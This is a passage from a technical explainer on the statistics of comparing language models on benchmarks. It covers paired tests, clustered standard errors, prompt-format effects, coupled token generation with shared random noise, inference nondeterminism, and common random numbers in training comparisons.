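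An overcautious test misses real differences. To detect a 25-point gap with 80% probability, the exact test needed about 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test about 43. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test at any sample size and accept the standard test if small overshoots of the 5% rate are tolerable. They advise against ever reporting the exact test or the continuity-corrected test. Chandrahas's library uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity correction above, so its McNemar p-values tend to be too large. All four versions agree about the 500 prompts, but they can disagree in closer cases. In one medical data set where the discordant pairs split 16 to 6, the standard test gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053.

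The paired bootstrap redraws whole prompts, so A's and B's scores on each prompt stay together. After several thousand redraws, the middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the interval. In the example, the interval runs from about 1.0 to 7.0 points, the same as the formula gives, and A ties or beats B in about one redraw in 200. Redrawing A's prompts and B's prompts separately gives the wider unpaired interval.

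Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many prompts. It is more useful for other kinds of scores, such as a median or an F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall across the whole test.

With a few hundred prompts or more, the paired standard error is a good default. It gives an interval and works for fractional scores. McNemar's mid-p test is better for right-or-wrong scores with few discordant pairs, but it gives only a p-value, so a separate interval is needed to estimate the size of the gap.

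### Small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to using Miller's intervals on small benchmarks. The intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal curve. Many newer benchmarks have only tens of prompts per task because good prompts are expensive to write, and with so few the approximation can fail badly.

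Suppose a test has 20 prompts. B solves four that A fails, A solves none that B fails, and they tie on the other 16. The paired formula gives an interval from 2 to 38 points, which excludes zero. But four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. If the models had tied on all 20 prompts, the standard error and the width of the interval would both be zero.

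Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results for each of several kinds of comparison, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 prompts, and checked how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 prompts and a single model, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons on small tests, intervals from both the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained it much less often than they should have.

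One recommended method is Bayesian and starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of values is before any results arrive. For paired data, a program draws 10,000 combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between them. It weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed answers, then takes the middle 95% of the weighted accuracy gaps as the interval. The program can also report the probability that B is better, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't provide.

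Their simpler alternative estimates each model's accuracy separately and subtracts one from the other. With a uniform prior, the accuracy of a model that solves *S* of *N* prompts follows a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. They call this method reasonable, and it takes only a few lines of code, but it loses the benefit of pairing. In the 500-prompt example, it gives an interval of about −1.6 to 9.6 points, the same as the unpaired formula.

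The simulations favour the Bayesian method in one respect, because the true values came from the same prior that the method assumed. This guaranteed that its intervals had the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true values that didn't match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones.

It is less clear how many prompts are enough. Wang treats the normal approximation as usable above about 100, while Bowyer and colleagues say "a few hundred" in their title and decline to name a threshold. A 95% interval that misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5% is a fairly mild failure, and Bowyer and colleagues' average includes models with accuracy near 0% or 100%, where the approximation is worst. For right-or-wrong scores, it makes more sense to count discordant pairs, where only one model is right, than to count all prompts. Two checkpoints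 from neighbouring training steps might differ on only 8 of 500 prompts, and the comparison then depends on those 8 alone.

### Prompts that come in groups

All the calculations so far treat the prompts as independent draws, but reading-comprehension benchmarks often include several questions about one passage, and multilingual benchmarks include the same question in many languages. Five questions about the same passage usually carry less information than five questions about different passages.

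Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For paired differences, the formula is

**SE = (1/*N*) √[ Σ over groups of (sum of *d* − mean of *d* within the group)² ].**

Each group is summed before squaring, so wins and losses within a group cancel. If B alone solves five questions about five different passages, they add 5 × (0.96)², or about 4.6, to the total. If the five questions share a passage, they add (5 × 0.96)², or about 23.

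Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

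These ratios are for one model's score. The ratio for a paired difference may well be smaller, because a hard passage tends to lower both models' scores and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. Clustering still matters if B's advantage is concentrated in certain passages.

A rough correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation between the paired differences of two prompts in the same group. Suppose the 500 prompts consist of five questions on each of 100 passages. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error rises from 1.54 to 1.82 points and z falls to 2.2. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error is 2.28 points, z is 1.75, and the interval includes zero. The result stops being significant when ρ reaches about 0.19.

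The clustered formula also has a small-sample problem, because the variation between groups is estimated only from the groups in the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

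Redrawing whole templates in a bootstrap raised this to 85%, which is still too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the same approach covered the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two software repositories. It never covered the true score when the tasks came from one repository, because there was no second repository to redraw.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With few groups, this restored coverage to 93% to 98%, but coverage was as low as 76% for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Qiu tested single scores, so a paired comparison should use a ρ estimated from earlier paired differences. That ρ may be small on SWE-bench, because pairing largely removes the effect of task difficulty. When Qiu adjusted single scores for difficulty, the median correlation within a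 repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

Only some groupings need this correction. Anthropic advises clustering on whatever unit the benchmark's makers drew at random, such as the passage. Qiu shows why using MATH-500 problems grouped by subject and difficulty level. The design effect predicted the extra noise fairly well when the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw. When the mix stayed fixed, the ordinary interval was already wide enough, because the mix added no variation between draws.

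### More than two models

Developers often compare several checkpoints, and each extra pair is another chance of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. If A and B had been one of six pairs, the threshold would have been 0.0083, and their p-value of 0.009 would have been slightly too high to be significant.

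Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards. Pairing made less difference here, cutting the typical standard error of the gap between two models from about 1.57 points to 1.28. With or without pairing, five pairs differed significantly before correction.

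It is easy to lose the pairing in more elaborate software. On the same data, Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model, a regression that treats some effects as random draws, with a term for each subject but none for each question. The standard error was 1.57 points, as if the models had answered different questions. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30.

### When a shared format favours one model

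Even when both models get the same prompts, the tester's choice of instruction wording, layout, answer labels and worked examples may favor one model. *State of What Art?* (2024) produced thousands of paraphrases of benchmark instructions and found that simple rewording could drastically change models' scores and their relative performance.

*Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times on each of three benchmarks, changing only the worked examples. A model's best and worst runs differed by up to 12 points. The paper reports that the best and worst runs always differed significantly, but picking the extremes of eight runs makes a significant result more likely, which weakens this evidence.

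More seriously for a paired comparison, models don't always do best with the same examples. Across different sets of worked examples, the scores of Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B had a moderately strong negative correlation, so sets that helped one tended to hurt the other. If a tester uses one set for the whole benchmark, the choice of set may determine which model scores higher. The paired standard error won't reveal this problem, as with the plants on the brighter side of Fisher's pots.

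Suppose that changing the format shifts the gap between A and B with a standard deviation of 3 points. A tester who uses one format on all 500 prompts will still report a standard error of 1.54 points. But the uncertainty about the gap across formats is √(1.54² + 3²), or 3.4 points, so z is 1.2 instead of 2.6. Testing more prompts in the same format wouldn't reduce the 3-point part.

Li and colleagues propose drawing a new setting for every prompt. They randomise the worked examples, task description, prompt format and option labels, then average several such runs. Some prompts get a format that favours model A and others get one that favours model B, so these effects tend to cancel. In effect, prompts that share a fixed format form one large group, and randomising the format breaks it up. The correlation between a model's results on different prompts fell from 0.457 to 0.119 on the HellaSwag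 benchmark and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande.

This made scores more stable. The average of about three runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, whereas earlier methods needed about 6.5 runs to reach the same level. Some of the reduction in runs came from varying several factors at once, which helped even without a new draw for each prompt. The experiments used only 100 prompts from most data sets, and the analysis treated the factors as independent, though they may interact.

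Li and colleagues also calculate how often format luck would put the worse of two models ahead. If the true gap is δ, the probability is

**Φ( −|δ| / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) ),**

where Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value, σ_A and σ_B measure how much each model's score moves between settings, and ρ is the correlation between those movements. The square root is the standard deviation of a paired difference. With a true gap of 4 points and a σ of 3 points for each model, the ranking reverses 9% of the time if ρ is 0.5, 17% if it is 0, and 22% if it is −0.5. Their method lowered the average reversal probability among four models for every factor they varied.

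To keep the pairing, the tester should draw the setting once for each prompt and give it to both models. Prompt 17 might use numbered options and one set of worked examples, while prompt 18 uses lettered options and another set, but A and B see identical text each time. Subtracting one model's score from the other's still removes the difficulty of the prompt, along with any difficulty the format causes for both models. If each model got its own draw, B might face a confusing layout on a prompt where A had a clear one, which would add noise to the difference. The tester can easily share the draws by computing the random seed from the prompt's identifier.

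The number of formats matters too. With the same 3-point standard deviation:

| Format design for the 500 prompts | Standard error of the gap across formats |
|---|---|
| One format for all prompts | 3.4 points |
| Ten formats, assigned to prompts at random | 1.8 points |
| A new format for every prompt | 1.5 points |

Prompt formats may matter less than these studies suggest if the scoring is more flexible. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tried twelve prompt templates and traced much of the sensitivity to scoring rules that reject correct answers worded unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less and rankings were more consistent. It is therefore worth reading some of the failed answers before randomising anything.

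Randomising the format also means that the comparison is of the models' average performance across formats. A company that will always use the same instructions should test both models with those instructions, even if they suit one model better.

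## Using the same random numbers when models generate text

Even when two models get the same prompts, randomness in their outputs adds noise, which Wang found is usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison. Coupled generation reduces this noise by using the same random draws for both models, much as a simulation can send the same customers to two bank designs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out the theory and tested it on three families of models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025; final version 2026).

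### How a model picks a token

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software, the sampler, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the answer. All the intended randomness is in the sampler, so a tester can use the same random numbers for two models without changing either one.

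The Gumbel-max method is one way to sample. At each position in the answer, it takes three steps:

1. For every token, draw a number *u* evenly between 0 and 1, and turn it into noise with the formula *g* = −ln(−ln *u*).
2. Add this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Pick the token with the largest total.

With the formula for *g*, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The tester couples two models by using the same noise for both.

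Suppose the correct answer to a true-or-false question is "true". Model A gives it a probability of 0.6 and model B gives it 0.7. The draws are *u* = 0.4 for "true" and *u* = 0.6 for "false".

| Token | Shared noise | A's log-probability | A's total | B's log-probability | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.09 | −0.51 | −0.42 | −0.36 | **−0.27** |
| False | 0.67 | −0.92 | **−0.24** | −1.20 | −0.53 |

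A answers "false" and B answers "true". A is right whenever the noise for "true" minus the noise for "false" is above ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. B is right whenever that difference is above ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so any draw that makes A right also makes B right. Over many draws, both are right 60% of the time, only B is right 10% of the time, and both are wrong 30% of the time.

The difference between their scores is therefore 1 in a tenth of draws and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. With independent sampling, the variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. On 500 questions like this one, coupling reduces the standard error of the average difference from 3.0 points to 1.3.

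Two models can share random numbers with other samplers too, but they may then pick the same token less often. One common sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point. Suppose A gives tokens X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and B gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. At the point 0.55, A gets Y but B gets Z, even though Y's probability rose by a third and Z's by only a quarter. Gumbel-max can't produce this switch, because Y's total rises by more than Z's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. They expect coupling to help similar models even without this property, but by less.

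### When coupling reduces the variance

For a single prompt, the variance formula gives

**Var(difference, independent) = Var(difference, coupled) + 2 Cov(A's score, B's score),**

where the covariance is between the scores under shared noise. For a whole benchmark, this covariance has to be averaged over the prompts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues write their version with a covariance that also includes differences between prompts, which overstates the gain. Independent answers to the same prompts already benefit from shared difficulty, so coupling adds only the covariance within each prompt.

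Coupling provably lowers the variance in two situations. In one, only two answers are possible, each a single token, and both models give both answers a nonzero probability. Any sampler with counterfactual stability then lowers the variance. With coupling, the chance that both models are right is the smaller of their two success probabilities (0.6 in the example), compared with 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for independent answers.

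Their other theorem allows any number of one-token answers, with one correct answer and Gumbel-max sampling. It requires B's probabilities to be sufficiently close to A's, without specifying how close. In fact, this case doesn't need the closeness condition. Let *a* be the ratio of A's probability for a wrong token to its probability for the right one, and *b* the same ratio for B. Under Gumbel-max, both models are right with probability

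**1 / [1 + Σ max(*a*, *b*)],**

where the sum is over the wrong tokens. Independent models are both right with probability 1 / [(1 + Σ*a*)(1 + Σ*b*)], which is always smaller if each model is sometimes wrong.

The size of the gain from coupling depends on how similar the models are. Suppose A and B still have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, but on a multiple-choice question. A puts its remaining 0.4 on one wrong option, and B puts its remaining 0.3 on a different one. Because they make different mistakes, they are both right 48% of the time instead of 60%, and the variance of the difference is 0.34 instead of 0.09.

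Neither theorem covers longer answers. *Cord* (2026) has a result that looks more general, but its proof assumes that the two settings being compared are random draws from the same distribution. The paper's training method tries several such settings on each prompt with the same token-sampling noise, and the paper proves that sharing the noise never increases the variance of the difference in reward between two settings. The proof doesn't cover two fixed models, which could respond to the same noise in opposite ways.

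### Tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, along with three compressed copies of the largest, which store its weights less precisely. The main test used college computer science questions from MMLU, which the models answered with a single letter. They ran each question with ten seeds at a temperature of 0.7. For the two smallest models, coupling needed 40% fewer samples than independent generation to reach an error of about 3.4 points. For the most similar pairs, it needed up to 75% fewer, which corresponds to a quarter of the variance under independent generation.

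On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the programming problems in HumanEval, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its 8-bit copy. It gave almost no benefit for the other, less similar Llama pairs, which had no positive covariance within prompts and needed as many samples as without coupling.

The Mistral and Qwen results were similar. Among all pairs of eight Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. Coupling therefore saved less than 10% for most pairs on two of the three benchmarks, and the 75% figure is a best case.

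The tests also mostly used short answers. The GSM8K instructions asked for a single number, and Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode turned off. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and these experiments don't show whether coupling helps when comparing them.

Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it only works on the exact same model. The results for compressed copies suggest this is slightly too strict, though it is about right for unrelated models. Coupling looks most useful for compressed copies, neighbouring checkpoints and lightly fine-tuned versions of one model. It takes no extra computation if the tester already controls the sampler, so trying it has little downside.

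### Why win rates can change

Coupling changes which of A's answers appears alongside which of B's, but it doesn't change how often either model gives each answer. The expected gap in the true-or-false example is 10 points either way. A win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer is better, does depend on how the answers are matched:

| Sampling | B wins | A wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
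| Independent | 28% | 18% | 54% |
| Coupled | 10% | 0% | 90% |

B has 10 points more wins than A in both rows, so the ranking of these two models stays the same. With three or more models, the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, where each model's win rate is its average against the other two:

| Model | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | Independent win rate | Coupled win rate |
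|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% (third) | 5.3% (first) |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (third) |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

They suggest that a model's apparent advantage under independent sampling may come from the randomness of generation instead of a real difference. But in this example, the reversal depends on giving no credit for ties. Model 1 always solves the second prompt, but the others usually solve it too, so many of its successes end in ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate depends only on the gap in average success, and both kinds of sampling rank the models 1, 3, 2. Counting ties as half a win removes the problem for right-or-wrong scores. It may not remove it when answers have more than two levels of quality, because a narrow win then counts as much as a large one.

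The rankings also changed in an experiment with real models, in which GPT-4o judged answers to 500 chat questions. With independent sampling, the largest Llama model and its 8-bit copy were statistically tied for first, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupling, the original ranked first on its own, with a win rate of 36.7% compared with 35.6% for the copy. The reported margins of error, about 0.2 points, are too narrow to include prompt noise from only 500 questions, so these rankings apply to those questions and not to chat in general.

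The independent win rate estimates how often users will prefer B's answer when they see one separately generated answer from each model. The coupled win rate is closer to what a developer wants to know after compressing a model, namely how often the change makes the answer better or worse when both versions sample with the same random numbers. The coupled rate depends partly on the sampler, because two samplers can pair the same models' answers differently.

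*Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) describes a similar problem in medical trials. Doctors want to know how likely a patient is to do better with a treatment than without it, but they can't observe the same patient both ways. A common substitute is to compare every treated patient with every untreated one, which can lead to the opposite recommendation from comparing each patient with themselves. The same can happen with models. Suppose A's answers to three prompts have quality 1, 2 and 3, and B's have quality 2, 3 and 0. B wins on two of the three prompts. But if we compare each of B's answers with all three of A's, B wins three comparisons, loses four and ties two.

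Even and Josse propose comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same characteristics. The equivalent for models is to give both models the same prompt but separate random draws. Unlike a doctor, a model tester can also use the same draws for both.

### Why the same seed may not couple anything

The simplest way to try coupling is to give both models the same seed. This works if both models then use the same noise for the same token at the same position, but several things can prevent that.

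Two models' answers can diverge even when they use the same random numbers. Suppose that, given identical text so far, the models pick different tokens 1% of the time. The chance that their answers are still identical is 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. After the first difference, the models still use the same random numbers but apply them to different text, so a draw that favours the word "not" might correct one answer and make the other wrong.

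**The vocabularies differ.** The noise is assigned to numbered vocabulary entries, and entry 5,000 might be "cat" for one model and "ing" for another. Corvelo Benz and colleagues handled small differences within a family, such as 768 extra control tokens in one Mistral model, by sampling from the larger vocabulary and assigning zero probability to any token a model lacks. For unrelated vocabularies, they suggest converting both models to generate one character at a time, but the approximations involved might change the models' relative performance.

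**A shared seed may not keep the draws matched.** A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but not what each number is used for. If A's first answer has 200 tokens and B's has 180, a program that draws from one continuous sequence will start the second prompt at a different point in the sequence for each model. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulated epidemics, where one extra infection shifts the random numbers for later events. It solves the problem by using a hash function to compute each random number from a label for the event, so the same label always gives the same number. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) also attaches draws to events when it pairs runs of language-model agents. For text, the label could combine the seed, the prompt's ID, the position in the answer and the token's ID.

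SGLang, a program for running language models, already has much of what is needed to generate text from two models with the same random numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler that computes Gumbel noise with a seeded hash function and accepts a separate seed for each request. The sampler was built to make one model's answers repeatable, but it could also couple two models if the hash uses only information they share.

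Companies that offer models over the internet usually control the sampling, and testers can't see how it works. Even if two services accept a seed, a tester can't assume they turn it into the same random numbers. Coupling requires access to the next-token probabilities, so Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that companies could use coupling internally or share those probabilities with a benchmarking platform.

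### Servers that change the arithmetic

Even with a shared sampler, the probabilities can change slightly from run to run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A slightly different probability can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer.

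Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

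*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares model outputs across twelve combinations of graphics chip type, number of chips and batch size. At temperature zero, a small reasoning model's answers to over 90% of MATH500 problems diverged across the combinations when it used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, 2.2% diverged. On AIME'24, which has 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the combinations was 9 points with BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers.

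These two studies emphasize different causes, but their explanations are compatible. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of additions, and batching or a change of hardware alters that order.

Rounding can also make runs that share a seed diverge at higher temperatures. Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled answers per AIME'24 problem for Qwen2.5-7B. Across six combinations of chip count and batch size, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 points in BF16 and exactly zero with 32-bit numbers. This suggests that the runs shared seeds and that 32-bit arithmetic made their results reproducible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem as a shift in token probabilities, which may affect performance at temperatures above zero.

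The available fixes slow generation or use more memory. Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory use by 34% by storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its version of SGLang whose results don't depend on how requests are batched. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, which generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes parts where necessary. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers.

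*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that repeatable arithmetic and a shared seed solve separate problems. Coupling works best with both. An easy check is a null run, in which the tester runs model A twice with the same seeds but with the prompts in different batches. If the texts differ, something other than the seeds is affecting them. If they match, the tester can run B with those seeds and measure the covariance between A's and B's scores within each prompt.

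When the text can't be made repeatable, other parts of an experiment can still be paired. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, gave both versions of an agent the same seed and ran them on the same machine. Each pair shared a simulated world but not the random choices behind the text, because sampling on the servers remained unpredictable. The study therefore based its claims only on differences across several seeds.

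### Keeping the pairs in the analysis

If models A and B each give ten coupled answers to a prompt, A's first answer should be paired with B's first answer because they share a seed. Wang's estimator instead treats each model's answers as interchangeable, as if it used all 100 possible pairs. This is more accurate when the answers are independent. With coupled answers, however, 90 of those pairs have different seeds, and the estimator adds A's output variance to B's without including the covariance that coupling created.

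In the true-or-false example, it would give an output variance of 0.45 instead of 0.09. With 500 such questions and five coupled answers from each model, the standard error would be reported as 1.3 points instead of the correct 0.6. The tester would underestimate the precision of the estimated gap, but the gap itself would be the same, because averaging A − B over all pairs gives A's average minus B's average.

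To keep the benefit, the tester should subtract scores that share both a prompt and a seed, then average the differences within each prompt. The usual paired standard error across prompts then includes the effect of coupling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* assumes that the two models' output noise is uncorrelated when explaining how much pairing helps, but its standard error formula uses the observed differences, so it remains valid when the noise is correlated.

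Pooling is a more serious problem for a coupled win rate because it changes the quantity being estimated. With ten answers from each model, nine-tenths of the comparisons would be independent, so the result would be close to the independent win rate.

### Exact probabilities and temperature zero

When answers are one token long, a tester with access to the token probabilities can use the probability of the correct token as the score, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests. This is better than coupling. In the true-or-false example, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so the gap is exactly 0.1. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that this would work in their two-answer case, which is the setting with the strongest theorem for coupling.

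Sampling at temperature zero also removes the sampler's randomness, because it always picks the most probable token, but it can change the gap between the models. Both models in the example would answer "true" every time, and B's advantage would disappear. If their probabilities were 0.49 and 0.51 instead, a 2-point gap would become a 100-point gap.

Setting the temperature to zero may not reduce the total noise. In one example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, it triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4. A single answer sampled at normal temperature has the same total variance, with 1/12 from differences between prompts and 1/6 from sampling. Repeated answers can't reduce the noise that remains at temperature zero. In another example, the models' chances of success are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Temperature zero raises the average score from 67% to 75% and makes the variance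 between prompts about five times as large. It is still the right setting for testing a product that will run at temperature zero.

The table compares the methods on the true-or-false question:

| Method | Output variance of the difference | Expected gap | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent answer each | 0.45 | 10 points | None |
| Five independent answers each, averaged | 0.09 | 10 points | Five times as many answers |
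| One coupled answer each | 0.09 | 10 points | Shared vocabulary and control of the sampler |
| Exact probabilities | 0 | 10 points | One-token answers and access to probabilities |
| Temperature zero | 0 | 0 points | A product that will also run at temperature zero |

Exact probabilities are rarely practical for long answers, because the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every text that counts as correct. The remaining methods, coupling and averaging, can be used together. Each model answers the prompt several times, and each attempt uses a new seed that both models share.

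## Using the same seeds in training runs and simulated environments

A claim about training methods needs several training runs per method, and these take far more compute than extra answers from a trained model. Training both methods with the same seeds may make the comparison more precise for the same number of runs, if seeds that help one method also tend to help the other. Keeping the randomness matched is harder here than in coupled generation, because a training run uses many kinds of random draws and each can affect everything that comes later.

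| Source of chance | What the draws determine | What the variants need in order to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The numbers in the network before training | Layers of the same shape |
| Data order | Which examples the model trains on at each step | The same training examples |
| Dropout | Which of the network's units the program switches off at each step | The same units |
| Environment events | What happens in a simulated world, such as the layout of a map | Events that can happen to both |
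| Exploration | Which actions a learning agent tries | The same choice of actions |

One seed may control all of these or only some. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, every run starts from the same existing weights, so the seed affects only data order and dropout. The size of the seed's effect can also differ greatly between tests. Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points on LibriSpeech (read audiobooks) and by 8.57 points on Common Voice (recordings by volunteers).

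### Keeping the draws matched

As with generated text, a shared seed doesn't guarantee matched draws. Suppose B has one more layer than A, and the program uses a single random number generator. Initializing B's weights takes more draws, so the program then shuffles the data differently for each variant.

The remedy is to give each purpose its own stream of random numbers. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated epidemics. The paper's program turns the name of each decision into a number and adds it to the user's seed. A training program could do the same with names like "initial weights, layer 3" and "data order". B's extra layer would then have its own stream, and the other layers' initial weights and the data order would match A's.

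Draws can still shift within a stream. If B skips one dropout step, all its later dropout draws move up by one. Computing each draw from a label, as in coupled generation, prevents this. For dropout, the label could combine the seed, training step, layer and unit. Generators that work this way need not be slow. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* cites speed tests in which one of them, Threefry, was about 5% faster than the widely used Mersenne Twister, while another, Philox, took about twice as long.

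Choosing the labels takes some judgement, because they define which events count as the same. Suppose agent A enters a simulated room at step 10 and agent B enters it at step 14. Both agents find the same thing inside if the label contains only the room, but they may not if it includes the step. Labels also shouldn't include anything that the variants change, such as the agent's score so far, or the draws will stop matching as soon as the scores differ.

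A null run can catch some of these mistakes. The tester runs B's program with its intervention set to have no effect but still use random draws, as with a simulated vaccine that protects nobody. If the result differs from A's, the draws have shifted or the arithmetic isn't repeatable. A match is weaker evidence that the draws are aligned, since they might shift only when the intervention has an effect.

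Klein and colleagues tested how much matching the random draws helps by comparing their method with one that reused the seed but had a single generator. They simulated a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. When the programme reached 10% of women, matched draws gave equally precise results for maternal deaths with 38 times fewer simulations. When it reached 90%, the reduction was only threefold, because the programme itself changed much more of what happened.

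Common random numbers also helped less when the simulated period was longer. In a simulation of HIV prevention, they reduced the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 for a 5-year period, 2.3 for 20 years and 1.4 for 50 years. This isn't encouraging for training runs, which have many thousands of steps, each dependent on the ones before.

### When shared draws help and when they hurt

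Glasserman and Yao give conditions that guarantee common random numbers will help, or at least not hurt. The main condition is that both outcomes respond to the draws in the same direction, so that raising any draw never lowers either outcome, or never raises either.

For a single draw, the proof is short. Let *f*(*u*) and *g*(*u*) be the outcomes of A and B, and let *v* be another independent draw. If both functions increase, then *f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*) and *g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*) never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The average of that product is

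**E[(*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*))(*g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*))] = 2 Cov(*f*(*u*), *g*(*u*)),**

so the covariance can't be negative either. The result extends to any number of independent draws.

A queue with one teller meets this condition. Each customer leaves at

**departure = service time + the later of (own arrival, previous customer's departure).**

A longer service time can delay departures but never make them earlier. If two such queues share their random draws, a draw that lengthens the service time in both can only delay departures in both.

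The other condition is continuity, meaning that similar inputs give similar outcomes. With continuity, the variance of the difference between the two systems shrinks towards zero as they become more alike. Once they are close enough, matching each draw to its counterpart reduces variance more than any other way of assigning the draws.

The method of turning random draws into values also matters. Inversion uses exactly one draw per value, and a higher draw gives a higher value. Rejection sampling discards draws until one passes a test, so variants A and B may use different numbers of draws, and their later draws would no longer match.

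Neural network training doesn't obviously meet the main condition. There is no reason a higher starting value for one particular weight should raise the final scores of both methods. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and researchers have to measure the correlation.

Shared random draws make the comparison less precise when the variants respond to them in opposite directions. Suppose an agent runs a simulated market stall, with an even chance of sun or rain each day. Policy A sells ice cream and policy B sells umbrellas.

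| Weather | Profit under A | Profit under B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Rain | 6 | 9 | +3 |

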